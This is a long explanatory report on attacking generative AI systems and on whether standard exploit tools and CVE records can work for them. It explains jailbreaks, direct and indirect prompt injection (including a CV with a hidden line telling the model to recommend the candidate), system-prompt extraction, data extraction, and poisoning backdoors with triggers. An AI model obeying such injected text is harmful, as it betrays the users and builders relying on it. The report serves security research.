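# Standardised attack tools and benchmarks for vulnerabilities in generative AI systems

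## How generative AI systems are attacked, and the terms used for it

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content in response to an input. Like other software, they have vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an adversary can exploit to violate the policy of the system's owner. Security teams look for these by attacking the systems with the owner's permission. For conventional software, they can use shared tools such as Metasploit, an open-source collection of ready-made attacks that can often be used to test whether a server has a known flaw. Researchers and companies are now trying to build something similar for large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and for applications built on them. How far they can succeed depends largely on what the attacks are and which part of the system is vulnerable to them.

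### The parts of a language model application

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a program uses to predict how a text continues. *StruQ* (2024), a paper on defending applications against prompt injection, outlines how developers set these weights in at least two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next word. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples, so that it follows instructions, keeps to safety guidelines and can hold a conversation. Fine-tuning doesn't erase what the model learned in the first stage, so abilities that the developer doesn't want anyone to use can remain in the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes attackers who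 try to recover these abilities.

Most people use a model through an application, which is ordinary code that calls the model when needed. In an application that helps a recruiter sort CVs, for example, the builder writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain English that the code puts before everything else. The recruiter types a request, called the user input. To answer it, the code searches a store of CVs and pastes the relevant ones in beside the request, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The builder may also supply tools, such as a function that sends email. To use a tool, the model outputs its name and the details of the call, and the code runs it. If the application works in a loop, feeding the result of each tool call into the next prompt, it is an agent.

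A system may also have filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs. Many are language models themselves, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that these filters may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

These parts often come from different sources. One company trains the model, another hosts it, a third writes the application, and the CVs come from strangers. A weakness in one widely used model can therefore appear in many products, and a product can have weaknesses that the model alone does not. Someone testing the finished application from outside can often see that it failed but not which part was at fault.

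### Why instructions and data arrive together

Before each call to the model, the code joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, the retrieved documents and any tool results into one sequence of text, called the context. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes which token is likely to come next, the software adds one to the end, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The model has no separate input for commands. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'".

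Developers label the parts of a model's input. They can mark which text came from the system prompt and which from the user, wrap documents in delimiters, or add a warning not to follow instructions in the text that follows. Training can make a model usually respect these labels, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the system enforces. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary.

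Security people tend to think they recognise this problem from SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types fragments of SQL, the language of databases, into a web form and a badly written website passes them to the database as commands. Vassilev and colleagues call the two flaws similar, but David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. SQL injection has a proper cure, the parameterised query, in which the developer fixes the command in advance and sends the user's text separately, so the database engine can never run that text as a command. This cure relies on the engine handling commands and data differently, which a language model does not do.

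David C suggests a different comparison, with a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but he regards language models as "inherently confusable" and advises builders to limit the damage instead of waiting for a fix.

Both sources attribute the problem to the shared channel, but they disagree about whether anyone will ever find a fix like the one for SQL injection. Researchers are looking for one, and the ideas listed in the 2026 survey include blocks of context that the model can read but not obey, and outside programs that decide which content may authorise an action. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem.

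### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The cause lies mostly in the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues give two explanations for handwritten jailbreaks. The first is that training has competing objectives, because it rewards the model both for following users' instructions and for refusing some of them. An attacker can phrase a request so that the model follows the instruction instead of refusing. The second is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than general training does. The model may be able to interpret a request in an unusual encoding or a less common language that its safety training didn't cover. The application's builder can't remove either cause by rewriting the application, though a filter may catch the result.

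The cause is slightly different when a refusal depends only on the system prompt. Suppose the builder of a bank's assistant has instructed it to discuss only banking, and a user gets it to write poems. The prompt and the weights together caused this failure, because the builder relied on a written instruction that the model, as trained, does not reliably prioritise over the user's. Safety training did not fail.

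Someone with a copy of the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. This has much the same effect as a jailbreak but is not one, because jailbreaks work through the model's input.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that a model takes as an instruction against the intent of the application's builder or user. In direct injection, the user supplies the text. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and people often use the two terms interchangeably, but either can occur without the other. Getting forbidden output from a model with no application around it is jailbreaking without injection. A user who gets the recruiter's application to reveal its system prompt has injected an instruction, but may not have had to get past a refusal.

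Direct injection works because the application's code joins the user's text to the builder's, and the model's weights don't guarantee that the builder's text takes priority. Builders cannot rely on the system prompt staying secret. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some pairings of model and dataset. What else the attacker gains depends on the code. For example, an application that passes model output straight to a database gives the user a way into the database.

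Indirect injection reaches an application through outside content, such as a document, a web page or the result of a tool call. In an early paper on the idea, *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) showed that an attacker could plant text where an application was likely to retrieve it, and so attack the application without using it directly. Until then, people had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat service (which ran on GPT-4), code-completion engines, and applications they had built for the purpose.

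In the recruiter's case, a candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to recommend them. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses nearly this example, and describes the setting as a trusted prompt combined with untrusted data. The recruiter is the victim, as the user often is in indirect injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

The weights do not separate the CV from the request, the prompt puts them side by side, and the code fetches the CV, so all three contribute to this attack. The code also determines how much harm the attack can do. If the application only writes summaries, the recruiter gets a misleading summary, but if it can send email, the candidate may in effect be able to send email from the recruiter's account. David C's rule is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. He also passes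 on a remedy from an online discussion, which is to give a model handling text from some party no more privileges than that party has. A builder can apply this remedy without changing the weights.

Practitioners worry most about prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, drew on thousands of real incidents for its latest Top 10 security risks for applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026), and prompt injection kept first place, ahead of the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that relatively few incidents of prompt injection have been recorded, so the ranking must owe a lot to expert judgement. That may be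 right, since incident counts include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, but the count doesn't establish that prompt injection attacks are common.

### Attacks on what a model has learned

Training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data, which may include private or copyrighted material. This is possible because models memorise some of their training data in their weights. Vassilev and colleagues credit Carlini and colleagues with the first practical demonstration in generative language models. Carlini's team placed canaries, which are artificial strings that nobody would write by chance, in the training data and tested whether they could extract them. Later work recovered real training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by giving it the openings of passages and checking statistically which continuations came from the training set.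 Larger models are more prone to this, and an attacker who already knows part of a text can recover more of it.

A leak from the model's weights is easily confused with a leak from its context. If the recruiter's application repeats a private line from a stored CV, the weights may never have contained that line. The application's code added it to the context, and the builder can stop the leak by removing the CV from the store. A leak from the weights is much harder to stop. The developer has to retrain the model, use an approximate unlearning method, or try to filter the output.

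Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is being made. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data. This is plausible because developers collect text from all over the web, and some public datasets are lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and change their content. In model poisoning, the adversary tampers with the model itself, for instance by publishing an altered one for others to build on. Both attacks affect the model's weights, but they exploit how the developer gathered data or chose a supplier.

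Poisoning can give a model a backdoor, which makes it do what the adversary chose when a trigger, such as a word or phrase, appears in the input. The model may look normal the rest of the time. The trigger can also work as a jailbreak for any request. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors can survive both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. They are also hard to test for, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger may send thousands of inputs and see nothing wrong.

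People in the field also use "poisoning" for planting a document in an application's retrieval store, though this leaves the model's weights unchanged. The weakness is in the code that accepted and fetched the document. Vassilev and colleagues list this attack under indirect prompt injection.

### Red teaming, scanning and benchmarking

Red teaming is an open-ended effort to find a system's flaws by attacking it, including flaws that nobody had thought to look for. Scanning automatically runs a set of prepared attacks against one target and reports which seem to have worked. Benchmarking runs the same fixed tests on several models or defences under the same rules, so that people can compare the scores.

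Red teaming, scanning and benchmarking overlap in practice, because a red team may start with a scan and anyone can publish scan results as a league table. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), who introduced the scanner *garak* in a paper of that name, call it pointless to treat its results as a benchmark, because users configure each run for their own circumstances. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that benchmark suites measure robustness but do not cover the work of carrying out an assessment. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides that work into eight phases, from planning to remediation, and exploitation is only one of them.

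### The gap that the garak paper described

By 2024 several organisations, including OWASP, had begun to catalogue vulnerabilities in AI systems. Derczynski and colleagues observed that no framework existed for exploiting these vulnerabilities, whereas conventional software had Metasploit. Testers who wanted to try a published attack on a language model relied on the researchers having released their code, which often needed a lot of modification to run against other systems. Much of the practical knowledge circulated on Twitter and Discord.

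The same paper also gives reasons why the gap may be hard to close. It describes the notion of an AI vulnerability as "nebulous" and notes that companies update their models while people are using them, so an attack that works one day may fail the next. This leaves open how much of what Metasploit does for conventional software a tool could do for language models and the applications around them.

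Developers have since built several tools to fill the gap. *OpenRT* (2026) brings 37 attack strategies into one modular framework, and the agent in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* assembles and runs attacks from an operator's plain-language description of the goal. The analogy is disputed. Derczynski and colleagues liken adding an attack to garak to contributing an exploit to Metasploit, while David C warns against applying assumptions about conventional injection flaws to language models, where there may never be a patch.

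## What an exploit module is in conventional security software

An exploit module is a self-contained unit of code, with a standard interface, that exploits one vulnerability. Because the module's author has already worked out how to exploit the vulnerability, someone who has never studied it can choose the module in Metasploit, enter the address of a machine they have permission to test, and run it.

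### How Metasploit began

H D Moore started Metasploit in 2003 while working for a small consulting firm. The firm's penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, relied on scripts and altered public tools, and management said there was no time to build anything better. Moore (2010) recalls in *Metasploit and Money* that he built Metasploit for fun instead, at first as a game in which the exploits were the weapons and the target network was the map.

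After six months he had found the same faults in almost all public exploit code. Authors hard-coded memory addresses. They didn't record how much space there was for the attacker's own code, or which characters the target would reject. The attacker's code was often obsolete, and was embedded in the rest of the exploit. An exploit like this proves that a flaw is real, but a tester whose target is slightly different can't adapt it without first building a copy of the vulnerable system.

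Version 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits, and most people who responded disliked it. One of them, who had sent Moore a nasty email about the quality of the code, became the second developer. Version 2.0 followed in April 2004 with a new module format, and the developers rewrote all 19 of its exploits from scratch. Outsiders then began to send in modules. Moore says the core developers completely rewrote the first two or three modules from most newcomers before accepting them, but let the newcomers keep the credit. The modules were consistent because a few people edited them heavily, as well as because they shared a format.

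The developers then rewrote all the code again, moving from the programming language Perl to Ruby, partly because Ruby made it easier for one piece of code to build on another. Rapid7's *1495-Metasploit Framework 3.0 RELEASED!* (2007) reports that the new version had over 100,000 lines of code, with 177 exploits and 104 payloads. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in October 2009. The collection reached a thousand exploits in December 2012 (Rapid7, 2012), and developers were still adding features and fixing bugs in April 2026 (Rapid7, 2026).

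### How the framework divides the work

According to its developer guide (Metasploit, 2007), version 3.0 of the Metasploit framework is meant to let exploit writers reuse code they would otherwise have to copy or rewrite. Its lowest layer is a library called Rex, which handles network connections, common protocols and logging. The framework's core sits on top of Rex and defines the interfaces that modules must follow, and the user interfaces sit above the core. Modules are separate from these layers, so a contributor can add one without changing the framework.

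Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework* describes an exploit module as one that takes advantage of a vulnerability to provide access to a system. It delivers a payload, a separate module that does what the attacker wants once the exploit has worked, such as opening a command line on the machine. Encoder modules rewrite a payload's bytes, for example to remove characters that the target would reject, and NOP generators produce padding. Post-exploitation modules run after a break-in, for example to collect password hashes. Auxiliary modules run no payload, and include scanners and attacks that only crash a service. Evasion modules, which were added later, help payloads get past antivirus software.

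Metasploit's guide to writing modules classifies a module as auxiliary if it exploits a vulnerability without running a payload. Metasploit therefore uses the word "exploit" more narrowly than most security people do.

Separating the exploit from the payload saves a great deal of work, because an author can write a new payload once and use it with any exploit for the same platform that has room for it, instead of building it into each of the 177 exploits. Vulnerabilities often leave room for only a little code, so Metasploit's developers split some payloads in two. The exploit first delivers a small "stager", which opens a connection to the tester's machine and receives a much larger "stage" over it. According to Metasploit's documentation, this also lets the same stage work over different kinds of connection without anyone duplicating its code. A program called a handler waits on the tester's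 side and turns the connection into a session, through which the tester controls the target machine.

Each module also declares its options, named settings such as the target's address. The framework keeps them in a table called the datastore and can display them, so a tester who has learned to configure one module can configure the others. Much of a module's behaviour comes from imported bundles of shared code called mixins. One mixin lets a module communicate over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and another over SMB, which Windows uses for sharing files. The module's author writes only the code specific to the flaw. A framework's module contract is the set of inputs, outputs, parameters and metadata that every attack in the framework must declare.

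### One module, from patch to session

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in the Server service of Windows, which handles file sharing. An attacker could send the service a malformed request over the network and run code on the machine. Microsoft's bulletin is numbered MS08-067, and the flaw's CVE identifier, which names one vulnerability in one product, is CVE-2008-4250. Five days later, in *MS08-067 added to SVN trunk (3.2-testing)*, Moore (2008) announced a Metasploit module for the flaw.

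The module's path shows that it is a Windows exploit that works over SMB, and a set of fields describes it. In Metasploit's current template, the name should give the vendor, the software, the root cause and the type of vulnerability. The description should tell users what they need to know, because most of them, according to the guide, don't read the code. A references field holds the CVE identifier and links to advisories. Other fields hold the authors, the platform, the disclosure date and the limits on the payload, including the characters it must avoid.

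The most important field for a flaw like this is the list of targets. Each entry names a system or version and stores details that the exploit needs for it, such as a memory address. The list usually covers fewer systems than the flaw affects. Nmap's script for detecting the same flaw lists Windows 2000, XP, Server 2003, Vista, Server 2008 and a test version of Windows 7 as vulnerable. Moore's first module covered only certain English releases of XP and Server 2003, though he left instructions for adding other languages. It had no default target, so the user had to specify the exact release, and a wrong choice would crash the service. Rapid7 warns on the module's page that about a dozen other services in the same process would crash with it.

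Today a contributor submits a module as a pull request, a proposed change that other developers review and test before accepting it. The discussion often records which systems the author actually tested the module on, and Metasploit's user guide recommends checking this discussion. Modules from before November 2011, including this one, have no such record.

To use the module, a tester loads it, reads the description, and checks whether the machine is on the target list. If it isn't, the guide advises assuming that nobody has tried the exploit on that setup, and the safest course is to build a copy of the setup and test on that first. The tester then sets the options, chooses a payload and runs the module, which opens a session if the exploit works.

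### Checking a target without breaking it

Many modules include a check, which estimates whether the target is vulnerable before an attack. Metasploit's guidelines define six possible results. The AutoCheck feature can run the check automatically and use the result to determine whether the module should go ahead.

| Result | What it means | Does AutoCheck go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | The check took advantage of the flaw and has hard evidence, such as the output of a command | Yes |
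| Appears | Indirect signs, such as the version number, point to the flaw | Yes |
| Detected | The service is running, but the check can't tell whether it is vulnerable | Yes |
| Safe | The check failed to trigger the flaw, or didn't find the service at all | No |
| Unknown | The check couldn't get enough information, for instance because the connection timed out | No |
| Unsupported | The module has no check | No |

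The names of the results are a little misleading. A check also returns "Safe" when it can't find the service, so that result does not establish that a machine is safe. "Vulnerable" requires exploiting the flaw in a limited way, though under the guidelines, authors should not crash a machine to prove it is vulnerable. Checks are therefore non-destructive by convention, but the framework can't guarantee it.

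The developers introduced these definitions in 2014 and had to adjust hundreds of existing modules and other files so that users could understand what a result meant (Rapid7, 2014).

### Ranking reliability

Since version 3.3.3, released in December 2009, Metasploit has also given each exploit a rank. According to Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 3.3.3 Exploit Rankings* (2009), the rank indicates both how reliable the exploit is and how likely it is to harm the target. Testers can set a minimum rank for the exploits the framework uses.

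Rapid7's *The Modules Page* defines seven ranks. An "excellent" exploit never crashes the service, which normally rules out memory corruption, the kind of flaw in MS08-067. A "great" one has a default target and either detects the right target itself or checks the version first. A "good" one has a default target that suits the most common setup. A "normal" exploit is otherwise reliable but needs a specific version that it can't reliably detect, which fits Moore's first module for MS08-067. Below that are "average", for exploits that are generally unreliable, and "low", for those that succeed less than half the time on common platforms. "Manual" covers exploits so unstable that they mostly crash the target, as well as modules that do nothing until someone configures them specially.

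Only the definition of the "low" rank includes a success rate, and the definitions don't specify how many attempts an author should make or on which machines. A rank is mostly a developer's judgement about how an exploit works. It also puts reliability and safety on one scale, though an exploit could fail often without doing harm. Metasploit now requires new modules to include separate notes on stability, reliability and side effects. An author can state, for example, that a module may crash a service that will then restart, that the first attempt may fail, and that the module leaves files on the disk.

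### Scanners and templates

Other tools look for the same flaws without trying to take over the machine. Nmap is a network scanner that, according to Derczynski and colleagues, discovers machines and services by sending packets and analysing the responses. They modelled the mechanics of their own scanner, garak, on it. Nmap can find machines and services without knowing about any vulnerability, but it also runs scripts that look for particular flaws. The script for MS08-067 sends a request that patched and unpatched systems answer differently, and reports the machine as vulnerable, patched or unknown.

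Nessus is Tenable's vulnerability scanner. It runs a large collection of plugins, each a small program that tests for a particular problem, and collects their findings in a report. It has two plugins for this flaw. The one that Tenable (2008) calls local inspects the machine from inside, using an installed agent or a login, while the remote one tests it over the network. Plugins share their findings through a common store. According to the metadata in Tenable (2008), the remote plugin runs only if an earlier plugin has identified the system and the scan has not already established that the patch is missing. Both plugins give the CVE identifier, a severity score and a list of tools that can exploit the flaw, including Metasploit.

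Nuclei, an open-source scanner from the company ProjectDiscovery, goes further in separating the test from the program that runs it. Its tests are mostly declarative templates, text files that specify what to send and what to look for but leave the procedure to the scanner. A template typically has an identifier, a severity, one or more requests, and "matchers", which are conditions on the response, such as a status code or a phrase. The approach predates Nuclei. Rapid7's *Common vulnerability check examples* describes similar files for Nexpose, Rapid7's own scanner, in which an author names a Windows registry setting and the value the scanner should expect.

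A template is easier to write than a program, and easier to review because it mostly describes requests and responses. It is less suitable for an attack that has to calculate each step from the target's last response, or that depends on the layout of memory. Metasploit modules are full programs and can carry out both kinds of attack, but a reviewer may have to read a module's code to find out what it does.

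The tools work together because they use common names for products and flaws. Version 3.0 of Metasploit could already import results from Nmap and Nessus and match the listed open ports and vulnerabilities to its own modules. The CVE identifier is useful here mainly because it lets the developers of all three tools refer to the same flaw without having to coordinate.

### What makes a module reusable

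Other testers can run the MS08-067 module years after Moore wrote it because they can identify the target by its version, the flaw stays until someone installs the patch, a program can check whether the attack worked, and the payload doesn't depend on the exploit. Some conventional software doesn't meet these conditions either.

An exploit module can identify its target by version because thousands of companies run identical copies of the same product. But the version number is not always enough. According to Metasploit's guide, a bug is usually specific to a range of versions "or even builds", and the MS08-067 module also needed the language of Windows. Linux distributors often copy a security fix into an older version of a program without changing the version number the program reports. A check that relies on that number will then report a patched machine as vulnerable, which is a good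 reason for Metasploit to call such evidence "Appears" rather than "Vulnerable".

The condition fails completely for software that exists in only one copy. Suppose an online shop wrote its own checkout and forgot to stop customers from using the same discount code twice. This is a flaw in business logic, meaning the code runs as its programmers intended but the rules they wrote are wrong. No other shop runs that checkout, so nobody else could use a module for it.

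Exploits for logic flaws in widely used products can be reused. InfosecMatter's index of Metasploit modules includes one that uses a logic flaw in Veritas Backup Exec, a commercial backup program, to download files from a machine. That flaw has a CVE identifier, and the module is useful because many companies installed the same program. An exploit for the shop's software can't be reused because that software is unique, whatever kind of flaw it contains.

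An exploit module stays useful as long as some people haven't installed the fix for the flaw it targets. Microsoft released a fix for MS08-067 in 2008, but each organisation had to install it on its own machines. More than five years later, Rapid7 (2014) still called the flaw probably one of the easiest ways into a network.

By contrast, a company that runs a hosted service, such as email, can fix a flaw on its own servers for all its customers at once, usually without telling them. A module for that flaw would then no longer work. An exploit can also fail while the flaw remains. Windows has a protection, called DEP or NX, that stops the processor from running data as code. Moore's first module could get past it on XP but not on Server 2003, so it couldn't take over a Server 2003 machine with the protection switched on, even though the machine still had the flaw.

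A program can detect whether an exploit succeeded. If a payload connects back and opens a session, the exploit worked, and nobody has to interpret the result. A check can use equally plain evidence, such as the contents of a file that an outsider shouldn't be able to read.

Failure is harder to interpret, especially for memory corruption. When no session opens, the machine may have the patch, the tester may have chosen the wrong target, or the attack may have crashed the service. The tester can't always try again. According to Rapid7's page for the MS08-067 module, Server 2003 will often crash or hang on later attempts, even after a first success. Automated checks are also sometimes wrong. The April 2026 update fixed a false positive in a module for CouchDB, a database.

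In the shop's case, even a successful attack is hard for a program to recognise. The server accepts the second discount just as it accepted the first, and the order looks like any other. A person who knows the shop's policy can see the problem, but a program can detect it only if somebody first writes the policy as a rule it can test.

An exploit that lets an attacker run any code can deliver whatever payload the tester chooses, within limits on size, characters and platform. The Backup Exec flaw only lets an attacker read files, and some other flaws only let an attacker crash a service. In these cases, the flaw itself determines what the attacker gains. Metasploit handles them with auxiliary modules, which still get the shared libraries, declared options and metadata but can't use the collection of payloads.

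Metasploit's developers could therefore standardise much even where some of the conditions are not met. An auxiliary module without a payload is still easy to run for someone who did not write it. Being unable to recognise the target or observe success is a more serious problem, because the tester can no longer tell whether a result means anything.

### Early tools for machine learning

Before chatbots became popular, most research on attacking machine learning concerned classifiers, models that assign an input to a category. An attacker might alter a photograph slightly so that a model mistakes one object for another. In 2018, IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library of such attacks and defences against them. ART wraps each model in a standard interface, so the same attack can run against models built with different software.

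Some of Metasploit's design carried over well to ART. A program can easily check whether an attack worked, because the model's answer either changes or doesn't. But an ART attack is a general method that calculates a new input for whichever model the user supplies, often with access to the model's internal workings. People can reuse the method, but it doesn't include knowledge of a particular flaw in one version of a product, as a Metasploit module does. There may also be no patch for the weakness it exploits, although retraining can make a model harder to fool.

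IBM gave ART to the Linux Foundation's organisation for AI projects in 2020. In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues still cited it as an example of the libraries that AI red teams had for image systems.

Microsoft's Counterfit, a command-line tool released in May 2021, looked more like Metasploit. It collected attacks from ART and from TextAttack, a library for attacking text classifiers. The user wrote a short piece of code to send inputs to the target and return its predictions, then chose an attack from a list, set its options and ran it. Penetration testers could work in a familiar way without learning the mathematics behind the attacks.

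In February 2024 Microsoft released another tool, PyRIT, for generative systems. Microsoft said Counterfit was still useful for traditional machine learning but didn't meet its needs for generative AI, where attack methods had changed. Counterfit's attacks suited targets that return a label or a score, whereas a chatbot returns text that a person or program must read to decide whether the attack worked.

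## What counts as a vulnerability in a language model

Metasploit's module for MS08-067 identifies the flaw it exploits by a CVE number. To assign that number, someone had to decide that the Windows Server service had a vulnerability, and that it was one vulnerability rather than two. Rules for conventional software usually settle both questions. People who work on language models still disagree about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability at all and, if it is, whether the model or the application has it. Each exploit module in an attack tool exploits one vulnerability, so anyone building a library of modules needs a way to tell one vulnerability from another.

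### How a flaw gets a CVE identifier

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed security flaws. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign each flaw a number. Many CNAs are companies that number flaws in their own products. Others include research groups, national incident response teams and businesses that run bug bounties. All CNAs must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 25 August 2026.

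Under these rules, a vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, the attacker can read something, change something or stop something from working. After a semicolon, the definition continues with a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It isn't clear whether this second half restates the first or widens it. The difference hardly matters for most software, but it matters for language models, because a model that writes what its developer trained it never to write has broken a policy without necessarily revealing, changing or stopping anything.

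Once a CNA decides that a vulnerability exists and gives it a number, it publishes a record. The record must name at least one product that has or might have the flaw, using details such as the supplier, the version and the date. It must also describe the flaw in English, give its type or cause, and link to at least one public source other than the record itself. It should list the versions in which the supplier has fixed the flaw. The rules don't require a working attack or a severity score.

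CNAs count vulnerabilities as separate if they can be fixed independently. Products that are vulnerable because they contain the same code share one identifier, while products with similar mistakes in different code should each get their own.

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability, so a supplier's refusal isn't final. CNAs that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier anyway, so that people have a name for what the rules call a "Vulnerability-like" issue. CNAs must not base the decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules mention AI as an example.

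### How CWE classifies the mistakes behind flaws

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. The non-profit MITRE publishes it, and CVE records should use it to state the cause of a flaw. Version 4.20, released in April 2026, contains 944 weaknesses at several levels of detail. The most abstract are "pillars", and the most specific are "variants", which usually concern one language or technology.

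CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 weaknesses that are relevant to AI. Thirteen of them, such as a missing authorisation check, occur in many kinds of software, and the other four are specific to AI.

| Entry | The mistake | An example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | The product uses machine learning to recognise things such as images or sounds, but doesn't properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool it | A car's camera reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit |
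| CWE-1426 | The product doesn't check a generative model's output well enough against its security, content or privacy policy | An application runs whatever database command the model writes |
| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the user's input from the developer's instructions | A user gets a chat assistant to reveal its system prompt |
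| CWE-1434 | The product runs a generative model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs | A support assistant with its randomness set too high invents refund rules |

All four entries attribute the mistake to "the product", which uses a model as one of its components. This wording supports the view that the fault lies in the surrounding software, but the details of CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, support it less. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the entry as reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists several stages at which the weakness can arise, including training if the developer doesn't account for malicious inputs. A mistake made in training ends up in the weights, where the application's builder can't remove it.

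The entry also has guidance on when not to use it. Jailbreaks and indirect injections from a source the application should not have trusted may have a different root cause and need a different CWE. None of the four AI entries deals specifically with jailbreaks, although CWE-1426 could cover an application that fails to catch the forbidden output.

CIRCL shows 29 CVE records that cite CWE-1427, and some look like records for other software. The one for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program built around a language model, names the faulty function and lists versions up to 2.52.0 as affected and 2.53.0 as fixed. It also cites a second weakness, the acceptance of untrusted data along with trusted data. By contrast, the record for REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant can reveal its system prompt to logged-in users, lists no fixed version.

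In a note to CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, the maintainers say they still find it difficult to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses those attacks exploit. Most people use "prompt injection", for example, to mean something an attacker does, whereas CWE-1427 has to describe a mistake by the developer. Researchers who publish a new jailbreak usually describe a new attack and may not know whether it exploits a new weakness or one that other jailbreaks already exploit.

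### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a post on NVIDIA's technical blog, argues that models should almost never have CVEs of their own. According to NVIDIA, a CVE identifies a discrete, fixable weakness in a product. A model that responds to a hostile input is only doing inference, computing an output from its weights, as it is designed to do. Harm follows when an application gives the attacker access to the model without controlling the queries or checking the outputs. NVIDIA concludes that any CVE should therefore be assigned to the application or to the framework, the software that loads and runs the model.

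NVIDIA suggests asking whether a proposed CVE for a model describes a failure of the model at inference that violates a security property, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help people find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. It blames the theft of a model's weights on applications that allow unlimited queries or return too much detail, and successful jailbreaks on applications that fail to detect or limit hostile inputs.

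### Whether a model's flaw has to be fixable

Under the CVE rules, CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, although a CVE is most useful when there is a patch to install. They may also assign one to a product that has become insecure only because the world has changed. One example in the rules is CVE-2004-2761, which concerns a cryptographic algorithm that faster computers made unsafe. The algorithm still computes what its designers specified, and the remedy is to stop using it. A model with a weakness that training can't remove would be in much the same position.

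NVIDIA also writes about models as static files of weights, but many people use a hosted model, which its developer can change without telling them. A developer who retrains a hosted model to resist a jailbreak has in effect patched it. A critic of NVIDIA can argue that such a flaw was therefore fixable in the model itself, and that silent changes make a public record more valuable. Without such a record, a builder may never learn that the model behind an application was vulnerable last month.

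It is reasonable to doubt the usefulness of a CVE record about a hosted model, because readers can do very little with it. The old version has gone, and outsiders can't easily check whether the flaw went with it. The same doubt applies to hosted email, though, and the CVE Program already allows for it. A CVE Numbering Authority must tag a record as "exclusively-hosted-service" if all the products in it exist only as hosted services. Microsoft and Google have also issued CVEs for flaws in their cloud services that require no action from customers, as the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, discussed in December 2024 (CVE Board, 2024).

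### Whether a jailbroken model is working as designed

NVIDIA compares attacks on models with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts the contents of a database one bit at a time through a badly written website. The database works as designed, so the flaw is in the website. David C pointed out a problem with this comparison: the website's programmer could have used a parameterised query, but the builder of a language model application has no equivalent. The builder may have been unwise to trust the model, but had no safer way to pass it a document.

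Refusal is also part of the design, and a jailbroken model fails to refuse. This failure still counts as a vulnerability even if the model computed each token correctly, since the processor in a Windows server also executes every instruction correctly while an attacker exploits MS08-067. The maintainers of CWE take a similar view in their note, describing most weaknesses in terms of insecure behaviour, whether it results from design, code, configuration or, as in machine learning, data.

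NVIDIA's supporters could find a better reply in the CVE rules, under which the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not normally count as a vulnerability. For example, an antivirus program that misses a newly written virus doesn't necessarily have a vulnerability, because nobody expected it to catch everything. The same may be true of refusal training. If it only makes misuse harder, some misuse will still get through, and an ordinary jailbreak is an example of that.

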